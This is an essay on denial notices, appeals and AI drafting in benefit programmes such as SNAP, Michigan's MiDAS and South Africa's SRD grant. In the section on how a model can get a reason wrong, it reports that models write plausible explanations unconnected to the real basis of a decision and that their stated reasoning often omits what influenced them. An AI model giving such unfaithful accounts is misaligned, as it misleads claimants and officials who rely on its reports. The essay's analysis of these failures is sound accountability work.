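When a reviewer approves a wrong denial, the claimant is usually the next person who could notice the mistake. She may know something the agency doesn't, for example that the $500 in her bank account was a gift. But she can correct the error only if the notice shows that the agency counted that money.

A denial reason is the statement in a notice of why the agency refused, reduced or ended a benefit. It should let the claimant identify the fact or rule she disputes. "Your income is too high" doesn't do this, because she can't tell whether the agency used the amount she actually earns, added something to it or compared it with the wrong limit.

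Specific reasons also help when the denial is correct. A claimant who can see that the agency has his wages right, and that they are $300 over the limit, can skip the appeal and reapply if his hours fall.

### What American law requires

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court set the constitutional minimum for ending welfare payments. It held that New York City had to offer recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, and give them "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons". The court thought these rights were important because the recipients were disputing the facts the agency relied on, or how it had applied its rules to those facts. After the hearing, the official should state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind it, but doesn't have to write a full legal opinion.

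In *Goldberg*, the court found nothing wrong with the content of New York's notices, but the city also had a caseworker meet each recipient to explain the doubts about their eligibility. The court thought this combination of letter and meeting was probably the most effective way to inform people. An agency that replaces the meeting with an automated letter therefore can't assume that the letter alone satisfies *Goldberg*.

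*Goldberg* concerned people who were already receiving benefits, so it doesn't settle what an agency owes a first-time applicant. In SNAP, federal regulations cover both groups, in separate provisions. For cuts and terminations, *Notice of adverse action* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, generally requires at least 10 days' warning. The state must explain in "easily understandable language" what it proposes to do, why, and how the household can get a hearing. It must also give a phone number and mention any free legal help.

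The rule does not define a sufficient reason or require the state to show its arithmetic. The annotations in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *NOAA for Termination Model Notice Annotated* suggest that the reason should be specific, giving as examples a change in the household's situation or the particular requirement it failed to meet. (NOAA stands for notice of adverse action.)

Under one of the rule's exemptions, a state doesn't send an individual notice if it has reliable information that everyone in the household has died. Software that confuses a living person with a dead one could therefore end that person's benefits without warning the only person able to point out the mistake. The Texas bot that acts on death records does trigger a notice.

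Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid home care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and when some budgets fell, the notices didn't explain why. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts because the notices were inadequate. The following year, the trial judge ruled that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses in setting how many hours of home care disabled people received, and some people lost many of their hours. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* because the department appeared not to have notified the public properly before adopting it. That ruling concerned public notice of a new method rather than letters to individuals, so the Idaho case is the better precedent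 for a claimant with an unexplained denial.

### Explaining automated decisions in Europe and Britain

The main European ruling on explanations, case C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that her credit was insufficient. Yet the data Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her indicated very good credit, according to heise online's *ECJ*. Because the data did not fit the outcome, it did not help her work out what to dispute.

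According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Sending an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Nor is a detailed description of every step, as the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains. The court reasoned that people have a right to an explanation so that they can give their view and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the explanation.

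The words "actually applied" are a problem for any agency that asks a language model to explain a result afterward. An explanation of why someone like CK might fail a credit check, however convincing, would meet the court's standard only if it matched how the company had assessed her.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. National law can't automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure. An agency therefore can't refuse to disclose information just by citing a confidentiality clause in its vendor's contract, although the claimant may still not see everything.

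This right covers only automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and benefit claimants have to request the information. If an official really makes the decision, claimants have to rely on other law to get reasons. An agency that wrongly calls its AI's output a recommendation may therefore be withholding an explanation as well as a human decision.

In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to give people information about the actual outcome of their case without waiting to be asked, and not just repeat a privacy notice. The information should include the factors that contributed to the decision, whether profiling was involved, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. For example, someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which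 risk factors the system identified. The ICO also wants systems to keep an audit trail of the main decision points. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft gives this right to information more prominence than before.

The ICO's draft also applies only to solely automated decisions with significant effects. But a claimant needs to know which figure the agency used, regardless of whether software or a civil servant made the decision, so an agency would do well to meet the ICO's standard in every denial.

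### The notices that agencies send now

Much of what agencies send today would not meet that standard, with or without AI. Federal reviewers check samples of cases in which states denied, suspended or ended a household's SNAP benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that 44.5 percent of these cases in fiscal year 2023 had at least one error. Ho and colleagues' figure for mishandled denials comes from this report.

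| Problem in 2023 | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The decision was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| The notice lacked required wording | 4% |
| The state sent the notice late | 4% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |

A case can have several problems, and the total also includes procedural mistakes, such as a faulty request for documents. Out of 1,000 cases, about 170 had the wrong decision and roughly another 275 had some other fault. The households in those 170 cases most need a clear notice, but the published figures don't show how many got one.

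The overall rate was 23 percent in 2016 and had almost doubled by 2023. In 2024 it was 43.81 percent, with state rates ranging from about 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The 2025 rate appears to be about 38 percent, based on provisional figures in the *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025) from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS).

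The states buying AI to reduce payment errors also have much to fix here. In 2024, the rate was about 30 percent in Nevada, 41 percent in West Virginia, 50 percent in Michigan and 55 percent in Florida. These are percentages of cases, not money, so they aren't comparable with payment error rates.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Guide to Improving Notices of Adverse Action (NOAAs)* (2014) includes examples of the notices claimants receive. The only explanation in one notice was that the household had not done everything the programme's rules required. Another listed every possible ground for denial, with XXX beside the one that applied. A third gave failure to provide information as the reason, without identifying the missing information. People wrote or approved these templates long before agencies had language models.

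### How claimants read a rejection

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people whose SNAP applications had been rejected at least once. The explanations applicants received were too vague for them to fix the problem, so they often reapplied without knowing what to change. They also couldn't check how the agency had calculated their benefits. One participant didn't know whether a caseworker would treat money lent by a relative as a loan or as income, and thought all caseworkers should use the same rule.

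The participants then read a simulated rejection letter and questioned a chatbot that the researchers had built from GPT-4o and a state policy manual. They generally liked its answers. One contrasted the letter's two sentences with the chatbot's thorough, easy-to-understand explanation.

Five of the ten participants accepted what the chatbot told them without wanting to check it, even though the researchers had added warnings to the chatbot and stressed during the interviews that it could be wrong. The others were more careful, and one would have looked for the official website or called the SNAP office.

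The study had only ten participants, recruited through a Reddit forum, so it can't show how common this is among claimants. Nine had at least a bachelor's degree, and they rated their digital skills highly. The study does show that people can value an explanation for its clarity without knowing whether it is true. The chatbot had the policy manual but not a real case file, so it could explain how income rules work but could not find out whether an agency had entered someone's income wrongly.

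### How a model can get a reason wrong

A language model can write a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the result was reached. This is especially likely if one piece of software scores the claim and another writes the letter. Suppose a scoring tool rates a claim as risky because the applicant has moved three times, and an official refuses it because of the score. A language model that receives the file and the word "deny" will cite something in the file that could justify a denial, such as irregular wages, even though neither the tool nor the official used it.

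Using the same model for both jobs doesn't solve this. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models report what influenced them. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In most of these cases, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Those models are no longer current, and exam questions differ from benefit claims. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached an answer, unless the agency has tested this for its own tool.

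Models can also get the rule wrong, as Nevada's appeals tool did during testing. Ho and colleagues recount that New York City's chatbot told landlords they could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers. An official can catch an invented rule fairly easily by looking it up, but a real rule that doesn't fit the case is harder to catch. For example, a letter could accurately quote the rule that regular support from relatives counts as income, when the claimant's relative sent money only once.

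Vague reasons are a less dramatic failure but probably a common one. If an agency gives a model its old letters as examples, the model will write similar ones. Asking for a neutral, legally safe tone could also make the letters vague, because the safest sentence is often one that would be true of any denial.

Fluent writing can also affect the official. Bare multiple-choice answers misled many of the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment. A finished letter with an orderly explanation may be at least as persuasive, though the experiment didn't test letters. An official who reads the letter before deciding may take good prose as a sign that someone has already worked through the case. The same letter then goes to the claimant, so a convincing mistake can get past both people who might have caught it.

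### One denial, three notices

Suppose a programme has an income limit of $2,000 a month and doesn't count one-off gifts. A woman who earns $1,600 a month applies. Her sister has just given her $500 to repair her car, and the software that reads her bank statement records the deposit as monthly income. That brings her recorded income to $2,100, and an official approves the denial. The agency could send her any of the following notices.

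| Notice | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Vague | "Your income exceeds the programme limit." |
| Fluent but wrong | "We looked carefully at your earnings. Because your hours vary, we considered your wages over a longer period, and they come to more than $2,000 a month." |
| Checkable | "We counted $2,100 a month: $1,600 in wages (your March pay stubs) and $500 in gifts (your bank statement, deposit of 12 March). We treated the $500 as money you get every month. The limit is $2,000. Regular gifts count towards it, but one-off gifts do not." |

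The vague notice accurately states what the agency found, but the woman can't do much with it. She may conclude that the limit is below $1,600 and give up. If she reapplies at once with the same bank statement, she'll probably get the same answer. If she waits a month, the deposit may no longer be on her latest statement and the agency may approve her, but she will have lost a month of benefits without finding out why.

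The fluent notice could do more harm, because it leads her to dispute the wrong fact. She asks her employer for a letter about her hours and sends it in with six months of pay stubs. An official compares them with the $1,600 on file, finds they match and sees nothing to correct. She has disproved a reason that played no part in the denial, and the $500 is still in the calculation.

With the checkable notice, she can find the mistake in the words "every month". She knows the gift was a single payment, and the notice includes the rule that makes this matter. A short note from her sister or the next bank statement would support her. She needs to know only what the software recorded and what the agency did with that record, not how the software works.

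The CJEU suggests that people should learn how different data would have changed the result, but this helps only if the agency chooses the right comparison. "You would qualify if your income were $100 lower" is arithmetically correct but could lead the claimant to give up a shift. "Without the $500 gift, your income would be $1,600 and you would qualify" directs her to the incorrect entry. An agency can produce sentences like the second one by removing each item of income in turn and checking whether the outcome changes.

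#### The case against showing the calculation

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, has advised states against much of what makes the third notice useful. Its *Best Practices in Developing Effective Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Client Notices* (2014) recommends leaving out the detailed income calculation and any citations to regulations. Staff can easily mistype them, which may count as an error if federal reviewers pick the case, and many clients find long calculations confusing. The guide from the same year adds that 22 percent of American adults have only the most basic skills with numbers.

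These are sensible objections to printing the whole SNAP formula, with its deductions for earnings, housing and other costs, but they are much weaker against showing one sum and one limit. The same memo tells states to enter case-specific facts instead of codes and to specify which income limit the household exceeded. The guide also acknowledges that court rulings require some states to include calculations, and suggests grouping the figures under headings such as "Income" and "Bills" and replacing "deductions" with "costs that lower your income".

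A state could therefore show only the step the household failed, with the figures used in it, and offer the full calculation on a separate sheet. But if the agency left out a deduction, the claimant may not see the mistake without the full calculation, so the notice should also list the costs the agency counted. A line such as "Medical costs: none" could prompt an older applicant to mention her prescriptions.

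Citations help legal advisers, and one person Jo and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to cite the part of the regulations each answer came from. A denial reason can state the rule in plain words and end with the citation. Software that copies the citation from an approved list will also make fewer typing mistakes than a caseworker.

### Recording the reasons before the model writes

An agency that uses a model to draft notices can avoid most of these failures by having the official settle the facts, rule and calculation first, so the model only has to put them into words.

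1. **Decide.** The official reaches an outcome from the file before any draft exists.
2. **Record the facts.** For each fact that affected the outcome, the official enters the figure, the document it came from and how the agency classified it.
3. **Choose the rule.** The official picks it from the agency's current list, and the model never supplies one.
4. **Calculate.** Ordinary software adds up the figures and compares the total with the limit.
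5. **Draft.** The model turns this record into sentences and has instructions to add nothing.
6. **Check.** The official traces every statement in the draft to a document in the file, and deletes any statement that has no source.

In the invented case, the second step might have prevented the denial. An official who has to describe the $500 deposit, rather than just approve a total, will need to look at the bank statement and may notice there is only one payment.

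The last step has to go back to the file for the same reason. Suppose the record wrongly lists "gifts, $500, monthly". The model words this faithfully, so the letter matches the record, and someone will find the error only by comparing the letter with the bank statement in the file.

Software can confirm that every number and date in the draft also appears in the record, but it is less reliable at catching ordinary words that change the meaning. If the record contains "April pay stub not in file", a model could turn this into "You refused to provide proof of your income." The claimant may have sent the pay stub, and the agency may have lost it. "We do not have your pay stub for April" is accurate in either case and makes clear what to send.

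If an AI flag or score contributed to a denial, the official should record the evidence that confirmed it. A claimant can dispute an employer's letter that lists different wages, but she has no way to show that a risk score of 0.83 should have been 0.4. If the official has only the score, the agency doesn't yet have a reason to deny the claim. The notice should also identify any outside database the agency relied on, since a claimant may know that her employer's entry is months out of date.

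Filling in the record takes time that agencies hope to save with AI. But an official who has properly reviewed a claim already knows which facts decided it and shouldn't need more than a few minutes to write them down. If it takes much longer, the official was probably about to approve a denial without having reviewed the claim.

An agency can then test whether the notices work. The USDA guide recommends showing drafts to focus groups of 4 to 12 people who receive SNAP or have applied for it, and asking what confuses them. A harder test is to give readers a short description of a household and a notice containing a known mistake, and count how many find it. This second test needs more people than a focus group has. If 6 of 12 readers found the mistake, the true share could be from about 25 to 75 percent. If 50 of 100 did, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent.

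### What AI drafting could improve

Current notices are so poor that a model could help many people just by putting the official's findings into clear words. It is best suited to the 15 percent of cases in which the notice was unclear or too general. It cannot directly fix the 17 percent in which the decision was inaccurate, but a clearer notice gives those households a better chance of spotting the error.

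The USDA memo recommends writing at or below the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old. Few caseworkers have time to do that for every denial, and choosing a standard code is much quicker, but a model can write a specific paragraph from the official's record in seconds. When Jo and colleagues built their chatbot, the experts they consulted wanted even simpler language without losing necessary detail. This is difficult because the condition that makes a sentence longer sometimes decides the case. "Gifts count as income" is easier to read than "Gifts you get regularly count as income", but it would have hidden the error in the example.

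The memo also calls for fully translated notices, because some households can't read the whole reason in a letter that is half in English. Models make translation much cheaper, but an official who doesn't read Vietnamese can't check a Vietnamese letter against the file. The agency can reduce this risk by having professional translators prepare the sentences that state rules and appeal rights, so the model translates only the facts of the case. Bilingual staff could then check every letter that ends someone's benefits and a sample of the rest.

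**Consistency.** Caseworkers describe the same rule in different ways, and the people Jo and colleagues interviewed found it hard to predict how the agency would treat their circumstances. Drafts based on a single list of rules would give two households in the same position the same explanation, but they would also repeat any mistake in the list. If a state sends 50,000 denials a year and 2 percent use a badly worded rule about gifts, 1,000 households will get the same misleading sentence. If the agency has recorded which rule each letter used, it can find all 1,000, review their claims and send corrected notices. That would be almost impossible if caseworkers had each worded the letters in their own way.

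## Making appeals correct the errors that review misses

If a notice shows the figures, a claimant can see that the agency counted a one-off gift from her sister as monthly income. To get the decision changed, she still has to reach the agency, appeal before the deadline and prove that the money came only once. People who already receive a benefit can sometimes keep it until the hearing, but they may have to repay it if they lose. First-time applicants must manage without the benefit during the appeal.

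### Getting through to the agency

Missouri told people who applied for SNAP to phone a call centre for their interview. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analyses call data from *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit over the call centres. On average, 54.5 percent of calls ended before the caller reached anyone. One plaintiff dialled ten times in three days. About half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview. The judge found that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

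These callers wanted an interview rather than an appeal, but a claimant who wants to ask about a denial will often have to call the same kind of line. Their denials also involved no AI recommendation for a caseworker to review, so an agency could test its human review thoroughly and never notice these denials.

Congestion of this kind feeds itself. The standard formula for staffing call centres assumes that people who hang up never call again. SNAP applicants do call again, because they have nowhere else to go, and their repeat calls lengthen the queue for everyone. Daw and colleagues show that the formula therefore recommends too few staff. If we leave renewals aside, their equations for an overloaded centre imply that, in the long run,

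applicants who give up each week = new applicants − interviews that staff can complete.

If 1,000 people apply each week and staff can complete only 600 interviews a week, 400 people will eventually give up. If callers kept trying for longer, the queue would grow, but 400 would still give up. Telling claimants to keep trying may help one of them get an interview, but another will miss out as a result.

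### Thirty corrections in a thousand

Suppose an agency wrongly denies 1,000 claims, 5 percent of the claimants appeal, and 60 percent of those win. Appeals then correct

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30 denials,

and the other 970 stand. Better hearings alone would not change this much, since even a perfect appeal officer would correct only 50. To correct half the errors at the same success rate, the agency would need 83 percent of these claimants to appeal.

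Appeals can't replace review before the decision, because a small improvement in that review would prevent as many wrong denials as appeals correct. If reviewers catch 30 percent of a tool's wrong denials and 1,000 still get through, the tool must have proposed about 1,430. Each extra percentage point on the catch rate prevents about 14 wrong denials, so raising it from 30 to just over 32 percent would protect as many people as the appeals help. Those people would also never go without the money.

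An agency also can't judge its accuracy from its appeals. If the 1,000 wrong denials were among 10,000 denials, the agency would have reversed 0.3 percent of its denials even though 10 percent were wrong. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whose work on disability claims Daw and colleagues cite, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

Success rates also depend heavily on what the appeal officer may consider. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the Michigan unemployment agency decisions they reviewed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it did not have.

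South Africa's relief grant is at the other extreme. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners told a court in August 2026 that 99 percent of appeals fail. The campaigners also put the rate of wrongful exclusion by the grant's database checks at 33 percent. If that is even roughly right, the appeals are missing most of the errors. The 99 percent figure alone would not show this, because nearly everyone who appeals could be ineligible.

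### How Michigan accused about 40,000 people of fraud

Michigan's MiDAS system, which compared unemployment claims with records from employers and government bodies, issued fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. In most cases no official took part. Reports usually put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The agency counts 49,910 people with fraud cases from that period, including cases that an investigator also handled.

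Much of the trouble arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in April and May, then loses her job and claims benefits in June. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have worked through June while telling the agency she had no income.

MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion. It went to the claimant's online agency account, which many people had stopped using after their benefits ended. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that some people never got a questionnaire, and that anyone who didn't answer within ten days was treated as having committed fraud.

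Most people found out after the appeal deadline had passed, according to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). By then they owed penalties, and the agency was taking money from their wages and tax refunds and not answering its phones. At that stage of the case, the court was relying on the claimants' allegations.

Appealing on time did not necessarily help. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how the agency accused Grant Bauserman in December 2014 and billed him for $19,910. He protested within the deadline. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency looked at his evidence only later, and that September it declared its findings void and returned the money. Another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, said he had never received the agency's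 messages. By the time he wrote to appeal, he owed more than $8,000.

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. A partial review of about 22,000 findings then found that 93 percent were wrong, and when that became public in December 2016, Congressman Sander Levin called on the state to re-examine every case, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency finished re-examining the cases in August 2017, with these results for people who had never appealed:

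| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

The findings in the investigators' row held up better, but the agency still reversed almost half of them, which should worry anyone who relies on a person to check the software's output. The two groups may have differed to begin with, since the agency did not refer cases at random. "Reversed" means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone.

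Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period. Even if claimants had won every one, appeals would have corrected about a tenth of the wrong findings. The agency reversed the other 44,000 or so because it searched for them.

Getting money back took longer. The 2017 review led to $20.8 million in refunds. Bauserman, Broe and Karl Williams had also sued for damages. Williams's claim failed because he sued more than six months after the state first took his property. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can recover money from the state if they prove that it violated their right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists.

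The state settled that October for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Many others whom the state had wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement, because it covered only people whose money the state had first taken after a cutoff date (Michigan Public, 2022).

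### South Africa's relief grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults of working age who have almost no income. About 8 million people receive it. Applicants apply online, and software checks their bank accounts and government records, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. The rules that campaigners challenged disqualified anyone whose deposits came to more than R624 in a month, even if the money was a R700 loan from a friend.

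An applicant could appeal within 90 days, again online, but could not submit evidence missing from the original application. Someone refused because of that loan couldn't send a letter from the friend.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa found much of this unconstitutional. Its grounds were that:

- many of the poorest people have no smartphone or internet access, and other grants let them apply in person
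- the government's databases were out of date, and it was "absurd" to expect applicants to correct them
- the bank check treated every deposit as income, whatever the money was for
- the ban on new evidence made appeals too narrow, as the government itself conceded

The judge defined income as money someone regularly receives from work, business or investments, so a one-off loan does not count. To fix the appeal rule, he deleted the word "not" from the sentence saying claimants "may not" submit new evidence.

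The government had argued that a wider appeal would help anyone whom the automated checks wrongly excluded. Although the court had just improved the appeals, the judge was not persuaded, because applicants would have to wait too long for an appeal. That delay is a reason to get the first decision right.

He also concluded that the checks served to cut the number of recipients and save money. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations came in. But the same regulations lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software can't account for the whole drop.

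The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that obeying the High Court could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

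### What makes an appeal independent

A South African appeal tribunal could be impartial and still repeat the original mistake, because it had to work from the same information. An appeal is independent only if the officer deciding it can consider new evidence and reach a different answer. The claimant must be able to add documents, and the officer must be able to ask for more.

The claimant and the officer hearing the appeal both need to see the AI's output as the caseworker saw it, what the caseworker changed, and why. If a scanner read the claimant's weekly wage of $412 as $472 and the caseworker missed it, the claimant can quickly find the error in this record. The record matters just as much if the tool recommended approval and the caseworker overruled it. The agency has to save the output when the tool produces it, because a later version of the tool may produce a different one.

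Like the first reviewer, the officer should note a provisional outcome before opening that record. The officer should base it on hearing the claimant and reading the original documents. An agency that also uses AI in the appeal, as Nevada does, should keep the first tool's scores and summaries out of the second tool's input, because using a different model doesn't help if both start from the $472.

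The officer needs to see the output eventually, because it may explain how the mistake happened. A caseworker's typing slip probably affects one family, but if the software misreads a common pay stub format, it has probably done so many times.

**Looking for the same fault elsewhere.** When an appeal shows that software, a data source or a standard rule caused an error, the agency should search its records for every other case with the same cause. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 wrong denials in the earlier example came from averaging wages over a quarter. About 12 of the 30 successful appeals would involve this fault. Finding and reopening all 400 cases would bring the number of corrected denials from 30 to about 418, which is the 400 plus the 18 successful appeals with other causes.

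Michigan's experience suggests that this is realistic. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency had overturned 6,872 fraud findings by May 2017, 72 percent of which resulted from wage averaging. A search for similar cases after the first few successful appeals might have spared thousands of people.

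The same report shows how to handle cases where proof is hard to get. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages week by week, and employers often didn't. If the agency had instead asked each claimant to prove what they earned in one week three years earlier, many of the wrong findings would probably have stood. An agency that finds the same fault in multiple cases should reopen them without waiting for appeals, and stop collecting money from the claimants in the meantime.

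Such searches will still miss rare faults. If each wrongly denied claimant has a 3 percent chance of winning an appeal, as in the example, a fault that affects 400 people is almost certain to appear in at least one successful appeal. A fault that affects 40 people has about a 30 percent chance of never appearing in one (0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times). Agencies also need to decide random samples of claims again, including those that nobody appealed.

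### Fraudsters and trade secrets

Agencies may reasonably object that claimants who can see the AI's output will learn how to fool it. If people knew that a bank check ignored deposits below a certain size, some would split their payments. South Africa's Treasury defended the automated checks as protection against fraud and waste. The judge agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that they must be reasonable and fair, and that the state may not use them to keep out people who qualify. He did not rule on how much of the checks to disclose.

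An agency can resolve most of the conflict between explaining a decision and protecting its fraud checks by separating the evidence against a claimant from its methods for choosing whom to check. The claimant needs to know, for example, that the agency used a wage of $472 and where it got that figure. A dishonest claimant learns little from this, because he already knows what he earns. The agency can withhold its thresholds and the weight it gives each warning sign from claimants, as long as the appeal officer can examine them.

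Under this compromise, the claimant can't challenge what only the officer sees. The officer has to challenge it for her, and shouldn't uphold a denial supported only by a signal she was never shown.

Secrecy also keeps innocent people from defending themselves. MiDAS claimants did not know why the agency suspected them, so they could not explain that they had earned their wages before they lost their jobs. Among the cases nobody appealed, the agency eventually withdrew about 44,000 fraud findings and let about 19,000 stand, which means it had wrongly accused most of these claimants without telling them why.

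The trade secret objection is weaker, because a claimant rarely needs the vendor's code. She needs the input data, the output and a record of what the caseworker did with it, and most of that belongs to the agency or to her. When an appeal does depend on how the software works, for instance because a formula sets the benefit amount, the officer or a court can inspect the software in confidence, much as the CJEU requires for credit scores. The agency should put this right of inspection into the contract before it buys the tool, while it can still choose another vendor.
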